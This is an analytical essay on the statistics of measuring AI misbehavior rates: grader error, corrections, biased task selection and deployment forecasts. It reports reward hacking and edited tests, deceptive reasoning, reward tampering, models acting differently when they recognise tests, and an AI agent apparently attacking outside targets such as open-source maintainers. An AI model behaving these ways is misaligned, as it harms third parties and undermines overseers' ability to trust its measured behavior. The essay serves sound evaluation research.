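GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of AISI's test, or 12.0%. If the runs are independent, the Wilson interval is 9.5% to 15.2%. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, AISI used challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, so the 499 runs were on unusually hard tasks.

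The Next Web's report on AISI's post of September 28, 2026 gave different rates, 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 29.2% of 499 is about 146 runs, the two results cannot describe the same outcome in the same runs. AISI's summary of the post refers to "our new evaluation", so the higher rate probably comes from a later test, although a different definition of an attack could also explain it. The percentages are consistent with 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol, but also with thousands of runs of each model.

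Even when a paper reports counts, readers also need the number of scenarios to judge how uncertain the rate is. If the 499 runs covered 100 challenges and the correlation between runs of the same challenge was 0.5, the interval around 12.0% would extend from 8% to 18%. If they covered only ten challenges, it would extend from 4% to 33%.

An earlier AISI report included that number. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that these actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, presumably because some runs contained several instances. The rate per run is therefore 8.2%, not 15.6% (19 divided by 122). If runs of the same challenge had a correlation of 0.5, the 122 runs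 would provide about as much information about similar challenges as four independent runs.

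## Errors in deciding which runs count as misbehavior

A confidence interval for sampling error, even one that allows for clustering, is calculated as if every label were correct. But graders miss some misbehavior and flag some runs that contain none. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of runs with misbehavior that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of runs without misbehavior that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain misbehavior, and it depends on both the grader and how common the misbehavior is.

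### From the true rate to the observed rate

The flagged runs consist of the misbehaving runs that the grader catches and the innocent runs that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the invented test with 180 graded runs, a programmer found 24 real hacks. The grader had caught 15 of them, a sensitivity of 62.5%, and had flagged 3 of the 156 innocent runs, a specificity of 98.1%. The formula gives 13.3% × 62.5% + 86.7% × 1.9%, or 10%, the rate the developer reported.

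Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags innocent and misbehaving runs at the same rate. At 0, the flags carry no information and the correction fails because it would divide by zero.

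False alarms matter most when misbehavior is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs misbehave, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. It flags 80 of the 100, but it also flags 3% of the other 9,900 runs, or 297. The observed rate is 3.8%, almost four times the true rate, and 79% of the flags are false alarms. Even with perfect sensitivity, about three quarters of the flags would be false alarms. If 30% of runs misbehaved, 92% of the original grader's flags would be correct.

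When the true rate is high, misses outnumber false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which the two errors cancel. For this grader that rate is 13%, so the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 13% and too low when it is above.

### What grader errors do to a reduction

Suppose the observed rate falls from 10% for an older model to 4% for a newer one, a 60% reduction. The true reduction could be quite different:

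| Grader | True rate, older model | True rate, newer model | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 4% | 60% |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 97% for both models | 9.1% | 1.3% | 86% |
| Specificity 100%, sensitivity 80% for the older model and 40% for the newer | 12.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 92% for the older model and 98% for the newer | 2.8% | 2.6% | 8% |

In the second row, the grader would flag roughly 3% of runs even if neither model ever misbehaved. Subtracting 3 points from each observed rate leaves 7 and 1, so the true rate has fallen by about 86%. The sensitivity cancels out because it is the same for both models, but small errors in the specificity change the result substantially. At 98% specificity the true reduction would be 75%, and at 96% it would be 100%.

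In the third row, the newer model's misbehavior is harder to spot. The grader catches only 40% of it, and most of the apparent improvement comes from the grader missing more hacks. If it caught less than 32%, the newer model would be the worse one. In the last row, the older model often does something innocent that the grader mistakes for hacking, and the newer model does it less often.

A grader's errors can differ between two models even when a developer runs the same grader on both. Checking whether they do requires correct labels for some of each model's runs.

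### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that read the written reasoning of two models across a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking, a relative reduction of 56%. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations.

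The correction requires the monitor's specificity. Precision is a poor substitute because it also depends on how much of the dataset was deceptive, which the card doesn't give. If half of it was, a precision of 81% would mean that the monitor flagged about 20% of the honest conversations. Its rate in ordinary use must have been much lower, because it flagged only 2.1% of all gpt-5-thinking's responses there. So either less than about a tenth of the dataset was deceptive, or its honest conversations were harder for the monitor to classify than ordinary ones.

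The true reduction depends on which of these figures carries over to ordinary use. If 81% of the flags were right for both models, the true rates would be 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking, and the reduction would still be 56%. But a monitor that wrongly flags the same share of honest responses from both models is less precise on the model that deceives less, because it flags fewer real cases there among about as many false alarms. If that share is 1%, the true rates are 4.6% and 1.3%, and the reduction is 71%. In that case, 80% of the flags would be right for o3 but only 53% for gpt-5-thinking.

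Sensitivity might differ too, since gpt-5-thinking could deceive users while writing less about it in its reasoning. In a section added to the card in April 2026, OpenAI reports that, averaged over a set of tests, a monitor could infer more about behavior from gpt-5-thinking's reasoning than from o3's. This is some evidence against a drop in sensitivity, but it comes from test environments rather than these conversations.

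The card also reports that gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate, the share of its factual claims that contain errors, was 65% smaller than o3's. Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. That figure doesn't separate errors the grader missed from correct claims it flagged, so readers can't use it to correct the 65%. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, so the human labels weren't a dependable standard either.

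OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking on prompts representative of ChatGPT use. OpenAI believes that its process for removing personal details from conversations may cause the grader to produce false positives in this category, and that these may affect the two models unequally. One plausible mechanism is that GPT-5.5 makes more factual claims per response, which gives the process more to garble. OpenAI promised to investigate. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the explanation possible but added, "I'll believe it when it happens."

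On difficult prompts about hate, 86.8% of GPT-5.5's responses were acceptable, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so its apparent failure rate was more than twice as high. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations. The same table has no similar note for any score that improved. If a developer rechecks labels only when a result looks bad, the errors that remain will tend to favor its model.

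OpenAI also tested a monitor that rates the misbehavior of coding agents from 0 to 4. The monitor's recall was 100.0% and 99.1% on two sets of test cases, 97.6% on 21 real transcripts that staff had labeled as level 3, and 69% on 63 borderline ones. The real transcripts can only include misbehavior that somebody had noticed. If an earlier monitor found them, these figures overstate how much the new monitor would catch.

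To imitate an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior, the company removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated at levels 3 and 4. If a new model stops misbehaving in the ways its predecessor did but starts misbehaving in a way the grader's instructions don't cover, sensitivity could therefore fall by half, as in the example where an apparent 60% reduction was actually 20%.

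When misbehavior is very rare, even tiny differences in a grader's specificity matter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade OpenAI models in ChatGPT conversations. The grader flagged calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1, in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns. With a specificity of 99.9%, it would have wrongly flagged about 100 turns per 100,000, more than it flagged in total, so its specificity must have been at least 99.96%. Even then, many of the 35 could be false alarms.

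Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect. Because they graded their forecasts and the later real conversations in the same way, a forecast could match the outcome closely even if the graders were wrong about both.

### Hidden tests, language-model graders and human reviewers

On Anthropic's hack-prone coding problems, Claude Opus 4's reduction was 80% when measured by the classifier and 43% when measured by the hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared similar methods with human review. The researchers gave 154 hard contest problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent could read and edit the visible tests, but they held back up to ten more for each problem. A person then reviewed the submissions that at least one automatic method had flagged.

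The paper's tables show 14 confirmed hacks, nine of them on nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers. The hidden tests exposed seven of the 14 hacks. Four others passed the hidden tests, and the remaining three looked like honest failures because the agent failed even the visible tests. The hidden tests also raised false alarms. Of the 14 submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were hacks, three were "heuristic" solutions that exploited patterns in the tests, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

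Language-model graders did better. Among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 hacks and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296, for a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 99%. The paper's counts of flagged submissions fit 11 hacks rather than 12, which would make the sensitivity 82%. Most mistakes involved the faulty problems, where people could reasonably disagree about the right label.

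Twelve hacks are too few to measure sensitivity well, and the 95% Wilson interval for 10 out of 12 is 55% to 95%. The researchers also read only a sample of the unflagged submissions, so a hack that no method detected would probably not be counted as a miss.

Graders may do worse on larger projects than on short contest problems. Gabor and colleagues cite a study in which language-model graders were substantially less accurate on tasks from real software repositories. They also report that METR's grader wrongly flagged 4.6% of runs without hacks and missed 16.7% of hacks. METR counted 18 hacks in 789 runs of GPT-5. If those error rates applied to these runs, the grader would have caught 15 of the 18 hacks and wrongly flagged about 35 other runs.

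These results suggest two explanations for Anthropic's 80% and 43%. The first is that the true reduction was about 80%. Both methods would imply this if about 10% of honest solutions failed a hidden test and the classifier raised no false alarms. Anthropic's problems may have been harder than the contest problems, but 10% seems high, because among the contest problems with sound tests, only about 1% of all submissions were honest programs that failed only the hidden tests. The second explanation is that the true reduction was 43% and the classifier became less sensitive. In that case, the share of Opus 4's hacks that it caught would be only a little over a third of the share it caught for Sonnet 3.7. As Gabor and colleagues point out, Anthropic published very few details about its classifiers and no data on the accuracy of either method, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

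*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests graders on 517 invented but realistic coding sessions, of which 249 have no hack. Three software engineers checked the labels. GPT-5.2, the best grader, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but defines the score as a macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class of session, hacked and not hacked, and averages the two results. By that definition, tossing a coin for each session would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision but very poor recall, so nearly all of its errors were missed hacks.

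Deshpande and colleagues found that graders often excused a hack when the user in the session had accepted it or when the agent had openly described what it was doing. Graders' sensitivity could therefore fall for a newer model that explains its shortcuts more persuasively, and they could flag it less often even if it takes just as many shortcuts.

Graders were also much better at identifying mechanical hacks, such as edited tests, than hacks that depend on context, such as the use of leaked information. Suppose a grader catches 90% of mechanical hacks and 30% of context-dependent ones. In the older model, 9% of runs contain mechanical hacks and another 3% contain context-dependent ones. Training reduces the mechanical share to 1% and leaves the other unchanged. The true rate falls from 12% to 4%, a 67% reduction, but the observed rate falls from 9% to 1.8%, an 80% reduction. The grader still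 catches each kind of hack as often as before, but its overall sensitivity drops from 75% to 45% because most of the remaining hacks are context-dependent.

### What counts as a hack, and out of how many runs

Some labeling disputes are about definitions. GPT-5 labeled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions to the contest problems as reward hacking in the strict sense, and 25.3% if heuristic solutions counted too. A heuristic solution might solve small cases by brute force and return zero for all the others. Some people would call this cheating, and others a best effort. Gabor and colleagues classify it as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking.

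A 2024 paper studied reward tampering, in which a model changes the reward it receives during training. A reader picked out 48 suspicious transcripts from 32,768 runs and examined the first 25. The reader judged that the model had a malign motive in 14 of them, but was both clearly malign and silent about the edit in only 6. In many of the others, the model seemed to have edited its reward for confused but harmless reasons, such as trying to find the right answer.

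The reader suggested cutting the paper's figures for that experiment to a half or a quarter of their reported values. The researchers had argued that the model invents innocent explanations to avoid a penalty, and after looking at more examples the reader thought this more likely than before. The recheck covered one version of the instructions, and the first 25 transcripts weren't a random sample. The recheck also included only suspicious transcripts, so it could lower the count of malign runs but not add any that the selection had missed.

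The denominator can also be unclear. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 5% of the tasks on a newer set of hack-prone problems, as measured by hidden tests, and 14% as measured by a classifier. Gabor and colleagues could not tell whether the 5% was a share of all tasks or only of those whose visible tests the model passed. On their own problems, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the visible tests but failed a hidden test in 4.2% of all submissions, or 8.7% of the submissions that passed the visible tests.

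The size of a reduction can also depend on the denominator. If an older model passes the visible tests on 50% of tasks and hacks 10% of all tasks, then 20% of its passes are hacks. If a newer model passes on 80% and hacks 4%, then 5% of its passes are hacks. Hacks fall by 60% as a share of all tasks and by 75% as a share of passes.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of agents on machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts, reports rates for all runs and for those it counts as "engaged". The agent labeled Kimi K. hacked in 20.8% of all runs but 46.8% of engaged ones. GPT-5.4's rate was 50.0% on both measures, so it looks far worse than Kimi K. across all runs but about the same across engaged ones. Each rate is also an average over two language-model graders, so 50% could mean that both flagged half the runs or that one flagged 30% and the other 70%.

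### Correcting machine labels with a human-checked sample

People can't read every run, and machine labels are unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes earlier ways of detecting reward hacking as manual, dependent on language-model graders that may fail, or built by hand for a single task. One compromise is to label all the runs by machine and have people check some of them.

Lee and colleagues use the checked runs to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, then put these estimates into the Rogan-Gladen formula. Both estimates are uncertain, so the interval has to allow for three sources of chance. If *o* is the observed rate among *n* machine-labeled runs, *t* is the corrected rate, and people have identified *m*₁ misbehaving runs and *m*₀ innocent ones, the variance of *t* is approximately:

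[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *t*² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀] / *J*²

Suppose a grader flags 4% of a model's 10,000 runs. On the checked runs, it catches 80 of 100 hacks and also flags 9 of 300 runs without hacks. Correcting for these errors gives a rate of 1.3%, with a 95% interval from zero to about 3.8%. The uncorrected interval, 3.6% to 4.4%, is much narrower, but the corrected rate is well outside it.

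About 96% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so running the model another 10,000 times would hardly help. Checking 3,000 innocent runs instead of 300 would narrow the interval to 0.4%–2.2%. Lee and colleagues recommend checking a small pilot sample first, then using the results to decide how many runs of each kind to check.

Measuring the grader's errors once and reusing them for every model would take less work. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the grader's label depends only on whether the run truly misbehaved. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which that condition fails. Language models graded two other models' answers to exam questions with known solutions. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grades from Mistral Large put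 it 12.7 points behind (interval 7.9 to 17.3). The grader's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

Correcting both scores with the same error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The grader was scoring correctness rather than misbehavior, and it was unusually bad at judging Gemma's answers. But the example shows that a comparison can favor the wrong model with high apparent confidence, and that a correction that assumes equal error rates can increase the error.

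Fiedler got better results from a version of prediction-powered inference, which doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. In its simplest form, it adds the average difference between human and machine labels in a random checked sample to the machine's rate for all the runs:

corrected rate = machine rate on all runs + (human rate − machine rate on the checked sample)

Suppose a machine flags 10% of an older model's 10,000 runs and 4% of a newer model's 10,000. People then check 500 random runs of each model. They find no false alarms, but the machine missed 12 hacks in the older model's sample and 30 in the newer model's.

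| | Older model | Newer model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 10.0% | 4.0% | 60% (55% to 64%) |
| Missed hacks in the checked sample | 2.4% | 6.0% | |
| Corrected rate | 12.4% | 10.0% | 19% (37% lower to 3% higher) |

The machine labels seemed to show a 60% reduction, with a margin of about five points. After the correction, the best estimate is a 19% reduction, and the models may not differ at all. The machine labels still add some information, so the corrected intervals for the two rates are narrower than those from the 500 human labels alone. For the newer model, the margin is about 2.1 points instead of about 2.6.

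The version Fiedler tested also multiplies the machine grader's contribution by a weight that shrinks toward zero when the grader is poor, so the estimate then relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology example, this version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises developers with such a poor grader to weaken their claims instead of looking for the method that gives the most favorable result.

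The checked sample must include unflagged runs, since any missed hacks are among them. When misbehavior is rare, people must read many of these runs to show that few hacks were missed. Suppose a machine flags 0.1% of runs, and people read 300 random unflagged runs without finding a hack. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could still contain hacks, about ten times as many runs as the machine flagged.

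## From selected test tasks to ordinary use

A misbehavior rate depends on the choice of test tasks, as well as on chance and wrong labels. Developers usually build traps, collect past failures and look for hard cases rather than choosing tasks at random, and each of these methods can affect one model's rate more than another's.

### Tasks picked from the old model's failures

For one part of its Claude 4 tests, Anthropic hand-selected coding problems on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had "demonstrated some propensity towards gaming the task". Such a set covers the old model's weaknesses but not necessarily the new model's, which makes the old model look worse by comparison.

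Suppose an old model faces 1,000 tasks. It hacks half of them 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so its overall rate is 30%. The developer runs it once on every task and keeps the ones it hacked, which will be about 50 from the first half and 250 from the second. If the old model attempts those 300 tasks again, its expected rate is:

(50 × 10% + 250 × 50%) / 300 = 43%

A new model also hacks 30% of the time overall, but the tasks it tends to hack are unrelated to those the old model tended to hack. It therefore hacks about 30% of the kept tasks, and the developer sees a 31% reduction even though the overall rate hasn't changed. The table shows how the result depends on which tasks the new model tends to hack.

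| New model | Rate on all 1,000 tasks | Rate on the kept tasks | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak spots as the old model | 30% | 43% | none |
| Unrelated weak spots | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| Opposite weak spots | 30% | 17% | 62% |
| Unrelated weak spots, worse overall | 40% | 40% | 8% |

In the third row, the new model hacks 50% of the time on tasks where the old model hacked 10% of the time, and 10% of the time on tasks where the old model hacked 50% of the time. In the last row, the new model hacks a third more often than the old one but looks slightly better.

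The size of the distortion depends on *r*, the correlation between runs of the same task:

old model's rate on kept tasks = overall rate + *r* × (1 − overall rate)

In this example *r* is about 0.19. If it were 0.5, the old model would hack 65% of the kept tasks, and a new model whose tendency to hack particular tasks was unrelated to the old model's would seem to have cut hacking by 54%. If the old model were equally likely to hack every task, *r* would be zero and the selection would not bias the comparison.

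The developer must also leave the pilot runs out of the baseline. The developer kept only tasks that the old model hacked in the pilot, so its pilot rate on those tasks is 100%. Against that baseline, the same model would appear to improve by 57% when run again.

Anthropic's description of its hand-picked set doesn't include the number of problems or how often Sonnet 3.7 had to game one for it to qualify, so readers can't calculate how much of the improvement on that set came from selection. Selection probably doesn't account for all of it, because Claude Opus 4 also hacked less on the impossible tasks, which Anthropic wrote rather than picked from Sonnet 3.7's failures.

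Developers still have a good reason to test on past failures when they want to know whether they have fixed a known fault, because a comparison needs far fewer runs where misbehavior is common.

Testing on a fresh, unselected set of tasks would show whether the new model has faults of its own. In the example, the developer could draw just 200 tasks at random from the original 1,000 and run each model on them once. That would measure the difference between the models to within about 9 points, usually enough to show that the apparent 13-point improvement was not real. The developer could also run both models in the pilot and keep every task that either one hacked. The rates would still be too high, but the selection would no longer favor the new model.

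### How much rates depend on the tasks

In June 2025, METR published counts of reward hacking by an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. RE-Bench consists of AI research problems, and HCAST is a broader collection of mostly software tasks. METR found hacking in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench (30%) and 8 of 1,087 on HCAST (0.7%). It described hacking as "more than 43×" as common on RE-Bench, apparently using rounded percentages, but the counts give a ratio of 41.

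The rates differ even more from task to task. The rows for the remaining tasks are calculated from METR's totals.

| Tasks | Runs with hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| RE-Bench: Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| RE-Bench: Optimize a Kernel | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| RE-Bench: all other tasks | 0 of 55 | 0% |
| HCAST: Number List Steganography | 6 of 18 | 33% |
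| HCAST: File Recovery | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| HCAST: all other tasks | 0 of 1,063 | 0% |

On the two HCAST entries where METR found any hacking, o3 hacked about as often as it did on RE-Bench as a whole. Its overall rate was much higher on RE-Bench mainly because it hacked on a larger share of the tasks there. A test with equal numbers of runs from both sets would have given o3 a hacking rate of about 16%, and one with nine HCAST runs for every RE-Bench run would have given about 4%.

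METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software that connected the model to its tools was different.

METR also looked for hacking differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores by hand, then read every run of the three tasks where it had found hacking. On HCAST, a language model picked out suspicious runs for people to review. The language model probably missed some hacks, but even if it missed three quarters of them, the hacking rate on RE-Bench would still be about ten times the rate on HCAST.

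The wording of the instructions can also change the rate on a single task. METR tried five versions of the instructions for Optimize LLM Foundry, with 20 runs of each, and o3 planned a hack in 70% to 95% of runs, depending on the version. Asking it not to cheat made no difference. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a language-model judge found hacking in 10 of 10 runs, and clearer instructions didn't help. But hacking fell to 3 of 10 runs with an instruction that described more of the situation. With so few runs, the size of that drop is very uncertain.

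### Favorable measures and recognizable tests

Developers measure many behaviors and can headline the best result. If a developer compares two equally good models on 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement for the new model is about 40%. Even when every change is real, the best one can be unrepresentative. Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of behavior in real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and its successor GPT-5.4. Needless requests for confirmation fell by 61%, but 13 of the 20 rates rose, and misstatements about the model's use of tools more than tripled. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on LessWrong, describes a similar contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Misbehavior fell from 55.4% to zero in a test meant to recreate the conditions of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging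 Face, a site for sharing AI models, but only by a factor of two or three in more realistic work settings. To guard against this problem, readers can check whether the developer chose its main measure before seeing the results.

A model that recognizes tests can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs when it takes the situation to be real and 5% when it suspects a test. If training raises the share of runs in which it suspects a test from 20% to 60%, its measured rate falls from 25% to 15%, a 40% reduction, even though it behaves as before in situations it takes to be real. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that some alignment training in a study of o3 had this side effect, at least doubling the model's awareness of being evaluated. Most tests are also easy to recognize. When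 Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of conventional tests as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to only 5.4% of real conversations. Recognizing a test when asked doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but because it might, Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence of alignment.

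### Forecasting rates from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid many of these problems by testing new models on real requests. They take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grader labels it for each of the 20 behaviors. After the release, the same grader labels the new model's real conversations, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the outcome.

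The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release, and revised them on April 20, after the release but before any member had looked at the outcomes. The table gives six of the 20 results, in cases per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
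|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that misstatements about tools would triple, a useful warning before a release. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth. It predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

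OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. An error of that size would mean forecasting about 7 or 15 per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 gives about the same median error as the simulation, a factor of about 1.5, when calculated from the published rates for all 20 behaviors. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20, and it did no better overall on the accuracy score that the researchers had registered in advance.

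OpenAI emphasizes the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change on 8 of them. Developers most need to foresee these large changes, but nobody knows before a release which behaviors will change that much. Choosing the behaviors afterward also favors the simulation, because it guarantees that a forecast of no change will be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

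The simulation outperformed a test built from past failures. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real requests that made earlier models misbehave, so they resemble Anthropic's hand-picked coding problems. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

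Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because no model failed their tests for extremist content. In the other ten cases, the challenging prompts were right 7 times and the simulation 9 times, a much smaller difference. But the challenging prompts could also be badly wrong about the size of a change. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in actual use fell only 14%, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

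To find the source of the simulation's errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Because the requests matched those in actual use, any remaining difference had to come mainly from the simulated environment. The environment's effect explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI suspects the main cause was its use of different software to generate the replies, and says it has since fixed the problem.

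Rates in ordinary use also change over time. For a typical behavior, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. This variation is another reason to compare two models on the same conversations, as OpenAI did with Astra and Sol.

The ChatGPT study covered only part of ordinary use. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It also tested only one reply at a time, so it could miss misbehavior that develops as a user and a new model respond to each other. And people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one for.

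### Agents and outside auditors

Coding agents are harder to test this way because their behavior depends on files, websites and other software. An untested agent with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 past tasks from its own staff. It gave that model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original conversation, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

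To check the result, GPT-5.4 tried to pick out the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 also generated the simulated tool responses, so it may have overlooked flaws that the newer model under test would notice. The method can also reveal problems with a new model before release, as when OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

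Outside auditors can't see private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had recent OpenAI models write new final replies. About 95% of the resulting estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to confirm a 65% reduction, which changes a rate by a factor of less than three. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehavior connected with agents' work as for the rest.

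Sheahan and Carroll also found some support for artificial tests. They ranked models from several developers by how often GPT-5.4 found fault with their replies to WildChat users. They compared this ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which uses invented scenarios. For the 11 models in both sets, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. An artificial test can therefore produce much the same ranking as ordinary requests, at least when a language model judges both.

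This agreement can be consistent with the poor record of the challenging prompts because the comparisons were different. Petri's overall scores combine many behaviors and cover models from several developers, while the challenging prompts had to predict changes in single behaviors between successive OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure what the agreement means. Petri is meant to detect serious misconduct, such as deception and resistance to oversight, but its scores may depend heavily on ordinary faults such as made-up facts.

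### Small rates at large volume

A model that misbehaves in 0.01% of conversations does so once in 10,000, and most users will probably never notice. Over 100 million conversations, the same rate produces 10,000 cases. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the true number is between 5,000 and 20,000.

OpenAI's rates are per reply, and a conversation can contain many replies, so the share of conversations with misbehavior can be higher. If each reply has an independent 0.01% chance of misbehavior, about 0.1% of ten-reply conversations, or 100,000 in 100 million, will contain at least one case.

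Misbehavior can become less likely in each conversation while the total number of cases rises, if use grows enough. For example, if a new model cuts the rate by 65%, from 0.01% to 0.0035%, but use grows from 100 million to 300 million conversations, the number of cases rises from 10,000 to 10,500.

Some failures that matter at this scale are too rare for the simulation to measure. OpenAI puts the simulation's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a behavior at that rate would still occur 500 times in 100 million messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

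For rare failures, they suggest sampling more risky conversations and then correcting for their share of ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is risky and a model fails in 1% of those. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably contain no failures, while 10,000 risky ones would contain about 100. Multiplying the 1% by the share of risky conversations gives an overall rate of 0.001%, or 1,000 cases in 100 million conversations. This assumes the model never fails in the other 99.9% of conversations. If it fails in 0.001% of those too, the true total is about 2,000.

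## What a report must state for its rates to be interpretable

A developer that has finished a test already knows nearly everything readers need to interpret the result. It knows how many runs it made, how many the grader flagged and where the tasks came from. The main exception is the grader's accuracy, which the developer can learn only by having people check some of the labels.

The table lists the minimum a report should contain. The second column is enough to interpret a single rate, but comparing two models also requires the third.

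| Item | To read one rate | To compare two rates | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rates | The model's rate | Both models' rates | Mistaking a large percentage reduction for a large change |
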